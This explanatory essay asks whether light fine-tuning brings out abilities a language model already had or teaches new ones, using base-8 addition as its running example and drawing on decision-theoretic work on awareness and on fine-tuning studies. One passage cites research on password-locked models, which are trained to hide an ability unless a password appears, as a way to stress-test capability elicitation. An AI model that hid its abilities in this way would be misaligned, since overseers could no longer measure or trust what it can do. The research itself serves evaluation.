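# Latent capabilities unlocked by light fine-tuning as evidence of prior awareness

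## Background: training, prompting and awareness

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. A model sometimes fails at a task and then does it well after a very small change: training on a few examples, adjusting a small share of its internal numbers, or rewording the request. The term *unlocking* refers to this improvement, whatever its cause.

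When a model shows a new ability after light fine-tuning, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had, or it may have created the ability. Decision theorists draw a related distinction between a person who had a possibility in mind but neglected it and a person who had never thought of it. They call having a possibility in mind *awareness*, which in this sense does not imply consciousness.

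### Training and prompting

A language model is a neural network made of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. Weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training sets. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers train the network on a large and varied body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model is called a base model.

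Training happens in gradient steps. In each step, an algorithm measures the network's error on a batch of examples, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data after pretraining, usually to adapt the model to a task or a style of answering. It counts as light when it uses few examples, few gradient steps or few adjustable parameters.

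*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, the best-known way to keep the number of trainable parameters small. The method freezes the pretrained weights and trains only pairs of small matrices added to the network's layers. The product of each pair is a correction to a much larger weight matrix. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a pair of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable parameters, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method can cut the number of trainable parameters 10,000-fold, to roughly 17.5 million. In the original tests, it matched or beat full fine-tuning on the four models used.

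A prompt is the input that a user or program gives a model, and it does not change the model's weights. Prompts can contain worked examples, and models often continue the pattern. Ten examples can therefore reach a model either through training, which changes its weights, or through its prompt.

### An example: addition in base 8

In base 8 the only digits are 0 to 7, and a column carries when it reaches eight instead of ten. The sum 25 + 16 is 43, because 5 + 6 is eleven, which is one eight and three left over. Suppose a base model gets such sums wrong, usually giving the decimal answer, which is 41 here. A researcher fine-tunes it on ten worked sums, and it then answers several hundred new ones correctly. Many real results resemble this hypothetical case.

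The first explanation, *elicitation*, is that the model could already add in base 8. On this view, it learned the procedure from computing manuals and octal arithmetic exercises in its pretraining text. It added in decimal when given ordinary prompts because decimal sums are far more common, and the ten examples only indicated which procedure to use. The superficial alignment hypothesis, that nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability comes from pretraining, is a sweeping version of this view.

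On the rival explanation, *teaching*, the network had no procedure for carrying at eight, and training on the ten examples created one. A network that adds well in decimal already has most of the parts, and a short course of training might assemble them. This intermediate case is hard to classify because the network had the parts beforehand but not the whole procedure.

A model's scores before and after fine-tuning cannot show whether the training brought out a latent ability or taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical behaviour before fine-tuning, and that both elicitation and teaching improve performance as the data grow. They add that the distinction matters in practice because people with very little data and computing power may be able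 to bring out a latent ability, whereas the barrier to teaching a new one is higher and more predictable.

A real experiment with base-8 sums shows that even the word "succeeds" needs care. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma-2, a model with nine billion parameters, prompts containing 32 worked base-8 sums and then one more to complete. They sorted the test sums by how far the decimal answer was from the right one, with 100 sums of each kind:

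- Where the decimal answer was already correct, as in 60 + 16 = 76, the model left it alone 93 times.
- Where both digits needed changing, as in 13 + 35 (48 in decimal, 50 in base 8), it changed both 16 times.
- Where only the last digit needed changing, as in 25 + 16, it made that change alone 14 times.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the model first adds in decimal and then sometimes applies a correction, without reliably recognizing when one is needed. An overall accuracy figure would have combined sums that need the correction with sums that don't, and so overstated how much base-8 arithmetic the model performed. Gemma-2 is small by present standards, so the result is only weak evidence about what current models can do. The point about measurement still holds, so "success" in the invented example has to include the sums that carry.

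### Hypothesis spaces

What it means for an ability to be "already among the possibilities" is clearest for a learner that keeps an explicit list of them. One example is a program that tries to work out which rule of addition a teacher has in mind. It chooses from four rules, which make up its *hypothesis space*, and gives each one a prior probability. When it observes an answer, it updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior by the probability that the rule gave to that answer and then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

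| Rule | Prior probability | Answer to 21 + 13 | Answer to 25 + 16 | Probability after seeing 25 + 16 = 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 7 | 0.01 | 34 | 44 | 0 |
| Base 8 | 0.01 | 34 | 43 | 1 |
| Base 9 | 0.01 | 34 | 42 | 0 |
| Base 10 | 0.97 | 34 | 41 | 0 |

The example 21 + 13 = 34 has no effect, since all four rules predict it. The example 25 + 16 = 43 rules out the other three and raises the probability of base 8 from 1% to certainty. Donoway and colleagues call this hypothesis collapse. With *m* equally likely rules, the learner starts with log₂ *m* bits of uncertainty about the correct rule. For 1,024 rules that is 10 bits, and a single well-chosen example can remove all of it. They suggest that light fine-tuning may work so well for the same reason, if pretraining has already narrowed the options to a small set containing the right rule and the examples only pick it out. They offer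 the model as a conceptual illustration, not as a description of how neural networks learn.

If base 8 is removed from the list, every remaining rule has probability zero after 25 + 16 = 43, so the total is zero and Bayes' rule gives no answer. A learner that allows for occasional mistakes by the teacher would treat the base-8 sums as a run of mistakes and stay with the rules it had. No number of examples would bring it to base 8 by updating alone, because someone would first have to add the rule to the list.

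A neural network has no explicit list of hypotheses. Its weights determine a probability for each possible next token (a word or word fragment). Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain why a nonzero probability of producing an output is too weak a test of whether a hypothesis is in the network's space. A language model gives some probability above zero to a vast number of token sequences, including ones it would never produce in practice. A network that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would give a one-token answer such as "43" one chance in 50,000 without being able to add at all. The base-8 rule also covers every sum, so a single correct answer is poor evidence that the network has the rule.

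Li and Liu propose asking instead what a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and further optimisation. This is closer to what people usually mean by an ability, but it makes the answer depend on the budget. The same network may count as having an ability if a researcher draws a thousand answers but not if she draws ten. Li and Liu acknowledge that their notion is diagnostic and that there is no single agreed way to measure it. Researchers therefore have to infer what a network could practically produce from indirect signs in its behaviour, the speed of its response to training, and the contents of its internal activity.

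### Unawareness and low probability

The learner with a list also illustrates the difference between a possibility that has a tiny probability and one that is missing from the list, which can look the same from outside. Suppose that base 8 is on the list with a prior of one in a million, and that each worked sum is ten times likelier under base 8 than under any rival. Six sums bring the odds to about even, and ten bring them to about 10,000 to 1 in favour, so even a very improbable possibility can recover quickly. If base 8 is missing, there is no probability for the sums to multiply. Adding it to the list is a different kind of change, which the literature calls *awareness growth*.

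The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, illustrate the same difference with a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. She is unsure whether the moth will eat the cactus, and she can weigh that doubt in the ordinary way. But it does not occur to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest. They count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. This definition is deliberately broad, so an agent can be unaware of a familiar possibility that slips her mind when she chooses, as well as one she lacks the concepts for.

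Economists who study unawareness distinguish it from assigning an event probability zero, which means being certain that the event will not happen. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) illustrates the difference with a buyer who is asked whether she has considered that her supplier's costs might be very high. If she is already certain that they are not, the question gives her no information, and her probabilities should stay the same. If she had never thought of very high costs, she would realise that she had missed something and might reconsider. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) quotes a related remark by the economist Burkhard Schipper that nobody can sensibly claim to give an event probability zero because she is unaware of it, since making the claim means thinking about the event.

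The two conditions also lead to different choices. Someone who is certain that an event will not occur ignores what a bet pays if the event occurs, but cares what it pays if the event does not. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2013) shows that neither payoff affects the preferences of someone who is unaware of the event.

The question test applies only partly to language models. A prompt that mentions base 8 may direct the network to a procedure it already has, or it may give the network material to build one, and the answers can be the same in both cases.

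Decision theorists care about the distinction because some agents commit early to a plan. Updateless agents, for example, keep to the policy that was best by their original probabilities. In choosing that policy, an agent accounts for possibilities it thinks unlikely, but not for ones it has never conceived of. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask whether the agent should reconsider its commitment when it becomes aware of one it had not conceived of.

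### Weighing an unlocking as evidence

Since nobody can consult a network's list of hypotheses, an unlocking has to serve as evidence, and the ordinary rule for evidence applies. An unlocking supports the view that the ability was there beforehand only as far as it is likelier when the ability was there than when it was not. In symbols:

odds of prior presence after the result = odds before × P(unlocking | ability present) ÷ P(unlocking | ability absent)

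The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that ten base-8 examples would unlock the ability in 90% of networks that already had it and teach it to 30% of networks that did not. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so a researcher who began at even odds should move to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. These numbers are invented, and in practice the 30% figure is harder to estimate. If ten examples also taught the ability to 90% of networks that lacked it, the ratio would be 1, and success would not be evidence that the network already had the ability.

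Some abilities are easier than others to teach with a small change. Base-8 addition is a short rule, and a network that adds in decimal only needs to learn to carry at eight instead of ten, so the 30% may well be too low. Translation from an unfamiliar language is much harder to teach this way. Ten sentence pairs cannot contain a vocabulary of thousands of words, so a model that translated fluently after seeing them must have learned most of the language earlier.

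Several experiments can make a stronger case than one, but their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the results are independent both given that the ability was present and given that it was absent. Fine-tuning the same network five times on the same ten sums gives little more evidence than doing it once.

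## Conceptual arguments: when an unused ability counts as awareness

The likelihood ratio compares networks that had an ability before fine-tuning with networks that lacked it, so it needs a definition of having an ability. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have studied the similar question of whether a person is aware of a possibility she could grasp but has not thought of.

### Implicit and explicit belief

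In standard logics of belief, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, including theorems that nobody has proved. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed several logics without this consequence. One of them requires an agent to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. An agent *implicitly* believes a statement if the statement is true in every situation the agent considers possible. It *explicitly* believes the statement if it is also aware of it:

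explicit belief = implicit belief and awareness

*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2006) gives the same definition of knowledge. In its model, awareness is a list of statements for each agent in each situation, and the modeller chooses the criterion for including a statement. The agent might need to be familiar with every basic proposition in the statement, or be able to work out within a given time whether it is true.

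Whether the network believes the right answer in the base-8 case depends on how the modeller defines awareness. The equation 25 + 16 = 43 in base 8 is a mathematical truth, so it holds in every situation, and every agent implicitly believes it, even a network with random weights. Only awareness can therefore separate a network with the ability from one without it. If awareness requires only familiarity, a network that has the notion of base 8 explicitly believes the right answer even while it prints the wrong one. If awareness requires being able to work out the answer in time, we have to decide whether the network "can" follow a procedure that it has but does not use, which was the original question.

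Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, object that the definition can treat knowledge as explicit when it should not. Suppose an agent implicitly knows a premise and that the premise entails a conclusion. It then implicitly knows the conclusion, and if it is also aware of the conclusion, that knowledge counts as explicit, even if the agent was never aware of the premise. By this definition, a network that is aware of 43 as a possible answer could "know" explicitly that 43 is correct without being aware of the carrying rule that makes it correct.

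The word "awareness" had several meanings from the start. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, finds four in Fagin and Halpern's work: being able to entertain a possibility, attending to it consciously, having considered it in one's reasoning, and being able to derive it within a given time. Elliott adopts the first and weakest, which he takes to mean having the concepts needed to represent the possibility. His example is Iggy, a member of an isolated tribe, who has no concept of a kangaroo and so cannot believe, doubt or suspend judgement about where kangaroos live.

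On Elliott's definition, fine-tuning on ten base-8 sums would rarely create awareness, because a network pretrained on computing manuals probably already has the concepts of a number base and of eight. The definition is easy to meet, since a person can understand what base 8 is and still be unable to add in it. Elliott also distinguishes the information that follows from an agent's beliefs from the part the agent can use in reasoning and decisions. Similarly, one layer of a network might compute a quantity that no later layer uses.

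### Refinement and expansion

The philosopher Richard Bradley, in his 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, describes how an agent's probabilities should change when new possibilities come into view. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, sets out his weather example. Someone thinking about tomorrow expects cloud, rain, snow or sun, and expects it to be either hot or cold, which makes eight possibilities. Her awareness can grow in two ways:

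- **Refinement.** She realises that the weather might be humid or not, which splits each of the eight possibilities in two. If she gave cold and cloudy weather a probability of 0.2, the two halves should still add up to 0.2.
- **Expansion.** She realises that it might be misty, which she takes to exclude the other four kinds of weather. She now has ten possibilities, and the old ones must give up some probability to make room. Bradley holds that they should keep their proportions, so if cold rain had 0.4 and cold snow 0.1, cold rain should stay four times as likely.

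The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø call the rule of fixed proportions *reverse Bayesianism*. The rule also covers refinement, since probabilities that don't change stay in proportion.

For the learner with a list of addition rules, adding a missing base 8 is an expansion. Suppose the learner gave base 10 a probability of 98% and bases 7 and 9 a probability of 1% each. Once base 8 is on the list, base 10 must remain 98 times as likely as base 7, but the rule does not determine how much probability base 8 receives. If base 8 receives even 1%, the single example 25 + 16 = 43 makes it certain. A learner that has just become aware of base 8 therefore reaches the same probabilities as one that had always listed it, so performance after the examples cannot show whether the learner was already aware of base 8.

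Bradley also holds that an agent can have attitudes only towards propositions it is aware of. On his account, if ten examples bring out an ability, either the agent was already aware of that ability and the examples only raised its probability, or the agent was unaware of it and had no attitude towards it.

Steele and Stefánsson give a more exact model. An agent's *awareness context* is the set of basic propositions it is aware of, and the agent also counts as aware of everything it can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". An agent aware that its rent might rise and that interest rates might rise is automatically aware that both might happen. An agent can therefore be aware of possibilities it has never considered. A network aware of both base 8 and the practice of writing answers backwards would also be aware of base-8 sums with backwards answers, so ten examples of such sums would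 not extend its awareness.

However, logically combining propositions about other bases does not produce "the teacher adds in base 8". The closest combination of "the teacher adds in base 7" and "the teacher adds in base 10" is "the teacher uses neither", which covers base 8 along with every other rule, and which a learner that thinks its list is complete will treat as impossible. So this model does not describe what a network does when it assembles a base-8 procedure from its decimal one. Elliott's definition allows more here, since concepts combine more freely than whole propositions do.

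In *Awareness*, a survey of the field, Schipper (2014) doubts that an agent who can think of each basic proposition can always think of them all together in one complicated statement. Being unable to connect one's thoughts is arguably a kind of unawareness, and a network that has every part of a procedure but never joins them may be unaware in this sense.

Steele and Stefánsson's definition of awareness is stricter than either account of combination. It excludes possibilities that an agent can use only after more evidence, and ten worked examples are more evidence. If the network could not use base 8 at all until it saw them, it was unaware of base 8 beforehand, even if the procedure was already in its weights. To count as aware, it would need to have taken base 8 into account in some way before it saw the examples, for instance by hedging when a sum was ambiguous.

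### Attitudes towards possibilities not yet in view

Mahtani uses a pair of cases to argue that Bradley's account is wrong because agents do have attitudes towards propositions they are unaware of.

In *The Other Tenant*, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also give 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism requires the probabilities of "Bob" and "a tenant" to stay equal, so as soon as you think of another tenant, you must give zero probability to her being the singer.

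Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule to cases where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the two old ones. The restricted rule gives a sensible result here. The landlord and Bob remain equally likely to be the singer, but each becomes a little less likely once the other tenant is included. If her probability is 0.2, theirs are 0.4 each, and the probability that the singer is a tenant rises to 0.6.

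In *The Other Tails*, you are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. Then you learn that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The restricted rule applies to heads and the lion as it did to the landlord and Bob, so giving Stonehenge 0.2 would cut heads to 0.4. That is plainly wrong, because heads should stay at 0.5 and only the lion should lose probability.

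The probabilities in the two cases have the same structure, but the right responses differ. Mahtani concludes that the right response must depend on something beyond your attitudes to the propositions you had considered, and proposes that it depends on your attitudes to propositions you had not considered. She adds an argument from surprise. You would be mildly interested to discover another tenant on your first visit to what looks like communal housing, but astonished to discover one in the home of close friends you have visited for years. The possibility had not occurred to you in either situation, so the difference must come from a disposition you already had.

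Applied to networks, this argument supports treating unlocking as evidence. Two networks might give identical answers to every ordinary prompt, yet when shown ten base-8 sums, one might pick up the rule at once and the other slowly. The networks must have differed before they saw the examples, but the difference need not have been an attitude towards base 8. The quicker network may only have had a cleaner decimal procedure to modify.

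A defender of Bradley could say something similar about the coin. You knew from the start that it was fair, which is a proposition about heads and tails, and this knowledge is enough to keep the probability of heads at 0.5. You have no comparable knowledge in the shower case, so the two cases are alike only if the description omits the coin's fairness. The argument from surprise withstands this reply better, although general beliefs about communal housing and close friends might explain much of the difference. Mahtani does not extend the account to radically new concepts or to childhood learning, the closest human parallels to a network that learns something for the first time.

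de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, keeps the standard theory of probability and describes awareness growth as an increase in discernment. Her example is someone holding a wrapped book who thinks it might be a novel or a collection of poems, and who has never heard of short stories. On her view, this person's possibilities already include a third, "something else", known as a catch-all. When she learns about short stories, the catch-all splits into "short stories" and "something else still". What looked like an expansion is a refinement, in which she comes to distinguish possibilities that she had lumped together.

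Critics object that nobody can assign a sensible probability to a catch-all, since nobody knows what is in it. De Canson replies that many ordinary propositions are just as hard to assess, and that some catch-alls are easy to assess. Scientists often have good reason to think that the correct theory in their field is one nobody has formulated yet. Halpern and Rêgo illustrate the same point with a family doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of relevant things that he himself is not, but he cannot name any of them.

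Steele and Stefánsson allow a catch-all only for agents who suspect that they have missed something. In *On Algebra Relativisation*, de Canson describes a filmgoer who can name only comedies and thrillers. If her possibilities were limited to what she can name, she would have to be certain that the next film is one or the other and should bet her life on it. Steele and Stefánsson could answer that their definition of awareness concerns one decision at a time, not what the filmgoer would accept on reflection. The example still shows that being unable to name a possibility differs from ruling it out.

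If awareness growth is increased discernment, fine-tuning on base 8 examples extends a network's awareness only if the network could not already tell base 8 apart from other unusual rules. A network that responds to "in base 7" and "in base 8" in exactly the same way lumps the two together, so ten examples that teach it to separate them extend its awareness. If it already responds differently to the two, the examples only move probability between possibilities it could distinguish. Li and Liu's warning about nonzero probabilities applies to catch-alls too, because a possibility can have some probability as part of a catch-all without the agent being aware of it.

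### Stored beliefs and the questioning of the slave boy

Mahtani's dispositions could be either of two kinds that the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished in a 1994 paper, "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe". A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds but is not thinking about, such as her belief about what her first school was called. A disposition to believe is only a readiness to form a belief when the question comes up. Almost anyone will agree that 7,413 is larger than 58.2, but few people had that belief stored before someone asked. Both dispositions produce a quick, confident answer, so the answer does not show which one a person had.

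Light fine-tuning raises the same difficulty. A network that has a base-8 procedure but seldom uses it resembles a person with a stored belief, while a network that can quickly build the procedure from its decimal one resembles a person who is ready to form a belief. Only the first network had the ability before fine-tuning, but training on ten examples might make both networks display it.

This dispute goes back at least to Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates claims that learning is really recollection and tries to prove it by questioning a slave boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with sides of two feet and asks for the side of a square with twice the area, or eight square feet. The boy first doubles the side to four feet, which gives an area of 16, and then tries three, which gives nine. After he admits that he does not know, Socrates draws diagonals across four copies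 of the original square so that they form a tilted square in the middle. The boy counts the half-squares inside it and finds that its area is eight. Socrates says that the boy's opinions were his own and that the questions only stirred them up.

The obvious objection is that Socrates drew the diagonals, which the boy never proposed, and that the boy's own attempts were wrong. Still, the boy did not simply repeat what Socrates told him, since he counted the half-squares and worked out the area himself. The scene is good evidence that he could already count, double a number and follow a diagram, but poor evidence that he already had the theorem, because almost anyone with those skills would have reached the answer under the same questioning. He could recognise the solution when he saw it, but could not have considered it before then. He was unaware of it on Steele and Stefánsson's definition,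 but aware of it on Elliott's as long as he had the concepts.

### What it means for a model to have an ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), which studies models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, distinguishes informally between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating single French words into English, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French-English dictionary is not.

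For base 8, the request "add these numbers in base 8" is clearly reasonable, and a full addition table is equivalent to the dictionary. Ten worked sums are harder to classify. A column in base 8 can hold 36 different pairs of digits, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as the same pair. Ten two-digit sums contain only 20 columns, so they cannot cover the whole table. A network that goes on to solve hundreds of new sums must have used something that the ten examples did not provide.

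However, the network may have already known ordinary decimal addition and used the ten sums only to work out where to carry. The same ten examples might therefore supply all of the missing ability to one network and almost none of it to another that had never learned to add. Whether a prompt is reasonable depends on what the network lacks, which is usually what is in dispute.

Greenblatt and colleagues point out two further limits. It is hard to show that a model does not possess a capability, because an undiscovered prompt might elicit it. Their definition also excludes capabilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out. If no reasonable prompt made the network add in base 8 but ten training examples did, the network did not possess the ability under this definition, even if its weights already contained the procedure.

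The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin offer a different definition in their 2024 paper "What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?". Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. They call this the conditional analysis, and it comes from a long philosophical debate about human abilities. Under this definition, a pianist who is reading a newspaper can still play the piano, and a network can have a base-8 ability that it does not use.

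The analysis needs an account of what it means for a network to try. If a network tries whenever a prompt clearly requests the task, then the Gemma-2 model that Ye and colleagues tested was trying and lacked the ability, since it usually failed when the decimal answer was wrong. But perhaps it was only continuing the most familiar pattern and not trying. Fine-tuning would then have made it try, and its success after ten examples would show that it already had the ability.

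Inferring a prior ability from success after fine-tuning is unsafe, because training may do more than make the network try. C. B. Martin illustrated this problem in 1994 with a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, but the wire is not live beforehand. The test creates the property it is supposed to detect, and fine-tuning could create a base-8 ability in the same way. In 1997, David Lewis proposed that the object must have some internal property before the test, keep it throughout, and produce the result because of it. For a network, this means that success after training must come from a structure that existed before training and survived it. This amended definition captures what elicitation means, but a record of the network's answers is not enough to check whether the network meets it.

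### Four grades of presence

These distinctions suggest four grades in which an ability can be present in a network.

| Grade | Definition | Base-8 addition |
|---|---|---|
| Representable | Some setting of the network's weights would compute it | A network of the same design, with other weights, could add in base 8 |
| Reachable | A light change to this trained network would make it compute it | Training on ten sums produces a working procedure |
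| Encoded | The network already computes it internally, whether or not its outputs use it | The network calculates 43 in its inner layers but prints 41 |
| Deployed | The network uses it to produce outputs under ordinary prompts | The network prints 43 when a user asks for the sum in base 8 |

Each grade implies the ones above it in the table. A network can run a procedure only when the text looks like a computing manual, and not on ordinary sums. The procedure still counts as encoded, because the network computes it on some inputs.

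Representability is too weak to be awareness. It depends only on the network's design, so a network can represent the same things with random weights as it can after pretraining. If representability were awareness, no network of fixed design could become aware of anything new, even through pretraining. By the same standard, a newborn would be aware of Finnish grammar because some arrangement of the connections in its brain would produce fluent Finnish. A large network can also represent an enormous number of wrong rules for addition, and representability does not distinguish base 8 from the rest. On de Canson's account, having a possibility in view means being able to tell it apart from others, and this requires particular weights.

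Reachability depends on the trained network, but fine-tuning may either elicit a reachable ability or teach it. Reachability corresponds to Audi's disposition to believe. Someone who picks up a card game after watching one round was not aware of its rules beforehand. Reachability also varies with the budget, like an ability in Li and Liu's sense.

An encoded ability is the best candidate for awareness without use because it resembles a stored belief, but the network must also be able to use it. If the inner layers calculate 43 and no later layer uses the result, the information is as useless to the network as the location of kangaroos is to Iggy, and the network is unaware of it on Steele and Stefánsson's definition. The case for awareness would be stronger if the encoded procedure affected other things the network does, for example by making it less confident in a decimal answer when the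 text has mentioned octal numbers.

Deployment shows that the network can use the ability, but a network can make full use of an ability without being aware of the relevant possibility.

### Skills and possibilities in view

Awareness, in the decision-theoretic sense, concerns possibilities, such as that the moth will eat native plants or that the teacher is adding in base 8. An unlocked ability is usually a skill. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is the case. For example, a cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, but most cyclists have never considered that they do this. Likewise, a network might carry at eight without representing "the teacher is using base 8" as something that could be true or false. Its success would show that it can follow the rule, but not that it ever represented the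 rule as one possibility among others.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disputed Ryle's distinction in a 2001 paper, arguing that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way to ride a bicycle. If they are right, every skill involves knowing a proposition. But they add that the person must know it in a practical way, which shows in what she does. A cyclist can have that knowledge and still be unable to use it when designing a bicycle. So even on their view, an agent can have a skill without the kind of awareness that matters to decision theorists, which requires being able to weigh the possibility when making a choice or committing to a policy.

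Skills also come in degrees, whereas Schipper treats awareness of a proposition as all or nothing. A network's accuracy on base-8 sums could rise from 14% to 50% to 95% over the course of training, and nothing in that curve would mark the point at which the network became aware of base 8.

Some skills, however, seem to require the agent to represent alternatives. Suppose the network may ask the teacher for the answer to one sum before it decides which rule she is using. Asking for 21 + 13 would not help, since every rule on the earlier list gives the same answer, but asking for 25 + 16 would show which rule is hers. To choose well, the network has to compare the answers the different rules give, which is hard to do without representing the rules in some form. If ten examples unlocked this skill, the case for awareness would be much stronger than if they unlocked addition alone.

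Even so, the skill would show only what the network represents after training, and the examples might have taught it to represent the alternatives. The network might also have learned a shortcut, such as asking for sums with large digits, which usually separates the bases without any comparison of rules. A researcher would need to vary the task so that the shortcut fails, for instance by including a rule that differs from ordinary addition only when the digits are small.

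Another response is to deny that unawareness is about missing possibilities. Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, suggests that a person who has overlooked something often had all the relevant facts but had not finished working out what they imply. In one of his examples, about campaigns against eating beef, someone knows that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that meat from smaller animals involves more days of suffering per calorie. If she then hears the argument that such campaigns could increase suffering, she learns the result of a calculation she had not done, without receiving any new evidence.

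West uses this idea to estimate how far a person can trust her current judgement that one action is better than another. Let *v* be her present estimate of the difference in value between them, and let *R* be the expected squared change in that estimate if she went on thinking indefinitely. He assumes that she cannot predict the direction in which further thought will move her, since otherwise she should move already. A standard inequality then gives

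P(further thought reverses her choice) ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + *v*² ÷ *R*)

If *v* is three times the square root of *R*, the chance of a reversal is at most 1 in 10. To estimate *R*, West assumes that people tend to think first of the considerations they consider most important. He compares the method to a chess program that searches for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing. Pedro Afonso, a commenter on the essay, objects that chess programs judge positions well because their developers trained them on many similar games, and that the future may not resemble anything people have practised on. West accepts some scepticism about estimates of *R* and grants that the bound may be too loose to be useful.

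On this view, a network that knows how carrying works and what a number base is has all the facts it needs for base-8 addition, and it fails because it hasn't finished the calculation. Even an ability that training assembled from existing parts would then count as one the network, in a sense, already had the basis for. This standard risks becoming as weak as representability, since every theorem of arithmetic follows from a few axioms that any competent network can state. A limit on computation, such as the "given time" in Halpern and Rêgo's second reading of awareness, would keep the standard from becoming trivial.

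West's proposal also suggests a test. If the network's only problem is an unfinished calculation, more time to reason should help it as much as examples do. A researcher could ask for the sum in base 8, give no worked examples, and let the network write out its steps before answering. If it succeeds, it lacked only the computation. If it fails however long it reasons but succeeds after ten training examples, the examples must have done something that more reasoning could not. They may still have brought out a procedure the network already had but could not use in its written reasoning.

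## Evidence from few examples and few parameters

Researchers who argue for elicitation mostly reason that if a model gains an ability from very little training, it already had most of that ability. Some count the training examples, and others count the parameters they adjusted. Both versions of the argument depend on how much the training could have supplied, and the count alone may not show that.

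### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known version of the argument in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model gains nearly all of its ability in pretraining, and later training only teaches it which formats to use with people. They inferred that a fairly small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

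To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and responses. Three-quarters of these came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared the fine-tuned model's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of Google's Bard in 58%. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of a version of LLaMa trained on 52,000 examples.

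The study is now mainly of historical interest, since the models it was compared against date from April 2023. Its main measure was which response people preferred, and people may prefer a response because it is well organised. The test therefore gave a lot of weight to format, which the hypothesis says is easy to learn. The 1,000 examples also contained a substantial amount of text, about 750,000 tokens, or roughly the length of five or six novels.

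### Competition mathematics

In early 2025, two groups extended the argument to hard problems with checkable answers. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters. Their hardest test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 problems for strong secondary-school students.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the model on 817 problems with detailed solutions. Its AIME score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, and its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 79.4% to 94.8%. They concluded that a model with enough mathematical knowledge from pretraining needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it.

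In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 problems, and its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when they made the model reason for longer by inserting "Wait" each time it would have stopped. They suggest that the model could already reason and that fine-tuning only activated the ability.

The two studies report AIME scores ten points apart for the same model before training, probably because one averaged 16 attempts at each problem and the other took the model's single most likely answer. Both studies' gains are too large for this difference to explain. A more serious limit is that both started with a model that Qwen's developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, rather than a base model. The results are therefore evidence about whether the model had the ability before it was trained on the last 817 or 1,000 examples,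 but they cannot show that the ability came from pretraining, as the superficial alignment hypothesis requires.

The best evidence for elicitation in *LIMO* comes from training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5, but its developers pretrained it on poorer mathematical text. After training, it scored 10.0% on the AIME and 60.4% on MATH500. The examples therefore cannot have supplied the whole ability. Qwen2.5 must have learned much of what it needed in its earlier training, though it could have learned the parts of the ability without the whole.

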